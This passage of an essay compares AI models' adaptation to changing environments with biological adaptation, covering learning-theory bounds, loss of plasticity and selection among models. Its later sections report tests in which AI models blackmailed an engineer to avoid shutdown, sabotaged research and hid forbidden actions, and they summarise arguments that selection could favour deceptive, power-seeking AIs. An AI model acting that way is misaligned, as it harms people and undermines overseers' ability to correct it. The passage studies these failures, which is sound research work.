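A delay narrows the gap only if institutions use it, as the inference states, and narrows it much only if it is also long relative to their adaptation time. For the slowest organisation, six months of hard work removes less than a tenth of the gap. Real institutions also adapt in steps, so the timing of a delay matters too. Six extra months could be worth a whole year to STOC if they included the date on which it sets its rules, but very little if they fell just after it.

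The encryption case shows where the inference is too strong. If a company's plans have to stay confidential only until 2030, postponing an attack from 2029 to 2031 protects them even if the company does nothing. Organisations also routinely replace old equipment, so a delay allows some unplanned adaptation. A short delay can therefore reduce harm by itself, but it does little to prepare a slow institution for what comes afterwards.

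A delay can also make the next change larger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's objections, including that labs held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Progress might then arrive all at once when the limit rose, much as gw believes happened at OpenAI in early 2026. For an institution that adapts slowly, a pause followed by a jump could be no better than steady progress. If only the leading labs paused, developers of open-weight models would keep catching up, so the pause would not give institutions more time to prepare for capabilities the leading models already had.

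Altman and Brockman's proposal avoids part of this problem because it ties each limit to a condition rather than a date. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's version, labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone, so the delay would last as long as that work took. But the milestone concerns the labs' own preparations, so labs could reach it while most encryption systems still needed replacing, unless the conditions for raising a limit also covered the institutions affected.

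## AI behaviour selected in one environment and used in another

Training an AI model means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well on some task. The task can change during training or after the developer has fixed the weights and released the model. Over longer periods, developers and users replace models, so the set of models in use changes even if each model's weights stay fixed.

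| Case | What adapts | How fast | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model still in training | Its weights | A little at every training step | Its errors are too large for its purpose |
| A released model with fixed weights | Nothing inside the model, though users can give it new information | Not at all until someone replaces it | More and more of its output is out of date or unsuitable |
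| A succession of models | Which models developers build on and users choose | With each new release | The models that people keep choosing serve people badly |

An AI model that is poorly matched to its environment does not go extinct, because anyone with a copy of its weights can still run it years later. The concept of lag therefore applies to AI more easily than the concept of an extinction threshold. A model has a critical rate of environmental change only if someone first decides how much error is acceptable.

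### A learner following a moving target

In the simplest version of the first case, a learner estimates a single number while the true value rises by k at every step. The learner sees the true value plus random noise with variance s², and moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards what it sees. Its average lag then follows the same rule as a population's lag behind a moving optimum:

next lag = (1 − a) × lag + k

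The lag settles at k/a. Noise adds a second kind of error. Each observation shifts the estimate by a times its noise, and every later step shrinks that shift by a factor of 1 − a. The variance V of the estimate therefore settles where

V = (1 − a)² × V + a² × s²

This gives V = a × s² / (2 − a), or about a × s²/2 when a is small. The expected squared error is the squared lag plus this variance:

squared error ≈ k²/a² + a × s²/2

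Increasing a shortens the lag but makes the estimate fluctuate more. The error is smallest when a = (4k²/s²)^(1/3). The table shows the trade-off for k = 0.01 and s² = 1, where the best a is about 0.074.

| Share of the gap closed per step (a) | Lag | Error from the lag | Error from noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
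| 0.074 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

If the target speeds up, the outcome depends on whether anyone readjusts *a*. The next table uses the same approximation, which slightly understates the error when *a* is large.

| Speed of the target (k) | Squared error, a kept at 0.074 | Squared error, a readjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
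| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

The error grows with speed in both columns, without a sudden jump. The maximum acceptable speed therefore depends on how much error the user can accept. If a squared error above 0.1 makes the estimate useless, the fastest acceptable speed is about 0.024 per step. If the user can accept a squared error of 0.2, the limit is nearly three times as high for the same learner.

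Slowing the change also helps a learner proportionally less than it helps a population. In the standard biological model, halving the speed cuts the loss of growth to a quarter. A well-adjusted learner's squared error is proportional to the speed raised to the power of two thirds, so the target must move eight times more slowly to cut that error to a quarter.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) generalises this result to problems with many variables and a single best solution. Its limit on the error also has a noise term and a drift term, and the best step size follows the same cube-root rule, apart from constant factors. Training a large neural network is not a problem of this kind, so the formula is a guide to the trade-off but not a forecast for any actual AI model.

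For a single moving number, a cleverer method could not do much better over certain ranges of noise and movement. Khodadadian (2026) proves in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* that, within these ranges, even a method that used all the future observations would beat a learner with a well-chosen constant a by no more than a constant factor in the worst case. Noise that persists from one observation to the next increases the error, because averaging removes less of it. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors, Khodadadian's bounds on the total squared error roughly double.

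The same paper measures movement by adding up the squares of the steps, so a sudden change counts for more than a gradual one of the same size. In the example with a = 0.074, a jump of one unit adds about 7 to the total squared error over time, while the same movement spread over 100 steps adds about 1.6. A learner, like a population, does better when change is slower, although the learner does not risk extinction.

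A developer needs to know the speed and the noise to choose the best step size a, but often doesn't. Khodadadian instead runs several learners with different step sizes and combines their estimates, giving more weight to the learners that have done well. The penalty for not knowing the right step size grows only slowly with the number of learners, but the method needs extra, unbiased observations of the target.

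A learner's decisions can change the target it is tracking. If a bank's model decides who gets a loan, applicants may change how they present themselves, and the decisions may alter their credit scores. Cutler and colleagues extend their guarantees to this situation, but the learner then tracks a rule that is best given the changes that rule causes. A different rule might cause changes that leave the bank better off.

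### Limits on learning a changing rule

Many tasks require a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and genuine emails. For these tasks, the drift, Δ, is the share of cases whose correct answer changes from one step to the next. The difficulty also depends on how flexible the possible rules are, which is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way.

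A learner can fit a rule to its m most recent examples. If m is small, it has too few examples to pick the right rule, which causes an error of roughly d/m. Increasing m reduces this error but includes older examples. The average age becomes m/2 steps, which causes an error of roughly mΔ/2. The best m gives an error proportional to √(dΔ), ignoring logarithms.

David Helmbold and Philip Long proved limits of this kind in 1994. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises these limits and Long's 1999 improvement. A learner can keep its error at or below ε if the drift is at most ε²/d, up to a constant factor, where d measures the flexibility of the rules. Halving the acceptable error therefore cuts the allowable drift to a quarter, and doubling the flexibility of the rules cuts it by half.

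Helmbold and Long also showed that for some common families of rules, no method can do much better. For example, for a family with ten adjustable boundaries, no learner can guarantee an error of 10% or less if the correct answer may change on 5.5% of cases at every step. This is a true critical rate, but here too a person has to choose the acceptable error.

The early methods needed to know the drift in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that much of the later work needed either this or several samples from each moment. Hanneke and colleagues avoid the need to know the drift by having the learner use the longest recent stretch of examples that a single rule still fits well. Their guarantee is nearly as good as if the learner had known the drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) achieves something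 similar for a broader range of learning problems. With these methods, the developer doesn't need to estimate the drift, but faster drift still leads to larger errors.

The guarantees for sorting rules also assume that the learner receives the correct answer after each case. A spam filter may get this feedback when users correct it, but a model that gives medical or legal advice may never get it.

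An evolutionary model also suggests that flexibility is a disadvantage when the environment changes quickly. In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) simulated selection among types that respond to cues from their environment. Types with more adjustable parameters could respond in more complex ways. When the correct responses stayed the same, the winning types were about as complex as the environment required. Simpler types missed real patterns, and more complex ones fitted passing noise.

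When the correct responses kept changing, simpler types outcompeted complex ones. The complex group usually contained an excellent type for each new environment, but that type started out rare and couldn't spread before the environment changed again. Members of the simple group differed less in fitness, so the group lost less fitness while its best type was spreading.

This result may also apply to some learners, because selection in the model follows the same equation as Bayesian learning. A type's share of the population corresponds to a hypothesis's probability, and the type's fitness corresponds to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. But Rappeport and Nitzan left out mutation, and each new environment in their simulations was unrelated to the last. The types also could not detect which environment they were in. A complex type that could do so might do better than a simple one.

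### Learners that stop learning

The tracking formula assumes that a stays constant. If a halves, the lag doubles, even if the target moves no faster. A learner could therefore fall behind a steadily moving target because it had been learning for a long time.

Researchers call this decline *loss of plasticity*. (In machine learning, "plasticity" means the ability to learn new things, not biological adjustment.) Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it by training image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In each task, the networks had to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

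In another experiment, the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million time steps while a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. With a standard learning method, the robot did well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every trial.

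Some remedies worked, including keeping the weights small. The best was to randomly reset a tiny share of the units that the network used least. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs a continuing source of random variation to keep learning, much as a population under steady change needs new mutations.

These networks were small by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

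At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. According to the fitted curve, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The curve predicts that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

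Those predictions extend the curve well beyond the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the effect was small in the larger models. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fits the first prediction. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, it found that billion-weight models originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens did worse after *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose). The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the most damage when the new task is badly matched to the original training.

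The decline can also occur when the task stays the same. Three of the smaller language models lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. None of the internal changes the researchers measured, such as units becoming nearly inactive, fully explained the loss.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well a single network learned after long training, and found that larger language models kept learning for longer. Rappeport and Nitzan's finding that fast change favours simpler types seems to conflict with this, but they modelled competition between types that did not learn.

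Developers can avoid loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn, by discarding the old network and training a new one on old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add a large amount of new data. But retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars each time, so developers can't do it every time the world changes.

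### A fixed model in a changing world

Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's weights before they release it. The model is then like the roe deer of Trois Fontaines, whose birth date did not change as spring came earlier. If the target moves steadily by k per step, the gap between it and the model grows by k × t over t steps.

At the speed of change in the earlier example, a model with fixed weights that starts exactly on target is more accurate than the best continuous learner for the first 23 steps, because noise no longer affects it. After 100 steps, its squared error is 1.0, about 18 times the learner's. Fixed models can still roughly match continuous learning if they are replaced often enough. Replacing the model every 40 steps with a new one that is exactly on target would keep the average squared error at about 0.053, nearly the same as the learner's.

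A new model is already out of date when it is released. If its training data end six months before release and its successor comes out a year after release, the model is 6 months behind at first and 18 months behind by the time it is replaced. Releasing the successor after six months instead reduces the largest gap only from 18 months to 12, because the six-month delay between data and release remains.

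Users can partly make up for changes since training by giving the model current documents or letting it search for them. Like plasticity in an animal, this lets a fixed model adjust its behaviour to new conditions. Both work only while the cues are reliable, and a model that receives an outdated or misleading document may do worse than one that receives none.

### Behaviour outside its training conditions

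A model can also be mismatched when it is released, because people use it in situations that its training did not cover. For example, when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 AI models, nearly all the training in good behaviour consisted of conversations, but by then people were also using the models as *agents*, which carry out tasks with tools such as email.

In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes acted against what their developers intended, which researchers call *misalignment*. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Training on conversations had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models used as agents.

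They then tried to fix the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
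| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also discussing its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The advice conversations used one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of dilemmas and worked as well, although the AI in them had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

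A separate, broader audit gives better evidence of behaviour in new situations. In that audit, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, shows the same pattern. Training on artificial dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

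Training close to a test can therefore be worse than useless as a safety measure, because it removes the warning the test would have given and leaves most of the problem in place. A biologist who measures a population only near its optimum can miss a tipping point for a similar reason.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

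Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents describing how they should behave, then gave them the usual training in good behaviour. Models with the same later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. Someone who examined only the final stage of training could not predict how such models would behave in other environments.

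These experiments used older models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that the tests miss. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training in good behaviour still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes such behaviour harder to catch by reading what they write.

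Training methods selected in one environment can still work in others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

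Each training run in that study took about 30 minutes, so developers may be able to correct a known failure quickly. But the agents needed tests that already measured the failure. For new kinds of behaviour, finding the problem may take longer than fixing it. In April 2025, an updated version of ChatGPT flattered users extravagantly and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, testing before the release did not reveal the problem, and it was discovered only through users' reports.

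### Selection among models

Developers often build a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which gives models something like ancestry. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, most were compressed copies and only two had offspring of their own.

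Related models resembled each other more than unrelated ones did, as biological relatives do. But on average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its offspring. Random mutation would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes are fast and have a consistent direction, because developers making new versions tend to change the same things.

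They found, for example, that models moved from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and that their documentation became shorter. Both changes may suit developers, but neither is obviously good for people who speak other languages or need to know how a model works. These findings come from developers' descriptions of their models, not from the models' behaviour, so some of the change may be in what developers write down.

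Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection among AIs will go badly for people. Natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and selfish species usually do better than altruistic ones. He concludes that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. If those agents are more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

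"Selfish" here describes an AI's effects, so the argument doesn't require AI systems to want anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control. But this definition is so broad that a model can count as selfish merely because customers like it and nobody understands it well.

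Two conditions for selection clearly hold, since models vary and new ones inherit much from those that developers build on. Some models also spread far more than others, as the IBM family illustrates. The inference that selection will make models selfish is weaker. Models have so far spread mainly because people chose to copy, run and build on them, whereas a virus spreads without anyone's permission. Selection among models is closer to the breeding of farm animals than to evolution in the wild, and its direction depends on what people reward when they choose models.

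People may still choose badly, because they can reward only what they notice. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests many candidate models and keeps the top-scoring 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the selected models average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates. If a harmful trait that nobody measures, such as telling users what they want to hear, has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, selection also raises that trait by about half a standard deviation. Genetic correlations can move a trait away from its optimum in the same way.

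The results on trained behaviour suggest how this could happen. If developers choose between models using a familiar set of tests, a model that behaves well only in situations like those tests will look as good as one that behaves well everywhere. A harmful tendency that the tests don't detect can survive this screening, much as drug-resistant pathogens survive treatment.

Selection can also favour behaviour that harms people other than those choosing the model. A user who wants to deceive a third party may prefer a model that helps, and a company may prefer one that replaces workers. Both may understand what they are getting, in which case better tests would not change their choice, though laws or liability might.

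But customers also value honest, obedient models, and developers have reasons to supply them. Anthropic changed its training after finding that its models would resort to blackmail in tests, and later models did better. This is selection in people's favour, at least for a failure the company could see. Laufer and colleagues did not measure whether deceptive or power-seeking models leave more descendants, so their data cannot show whether selection favours such models, as Hendrycks fears.

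Even if people now select which AI traits spread, that could change. If developers let AI systems choose which models to build on, or if models could copy themselves and pay for their own computing power, traits could spread without people rewarding them. Hendrycks's comparison with wild species would then fit much better.

Hendrycks proposes designing AI agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The first two measures change the models that people choose from, while institutions can also change what people reward. Developers can stop building on an open-weight model with a harmful trait, but they cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.
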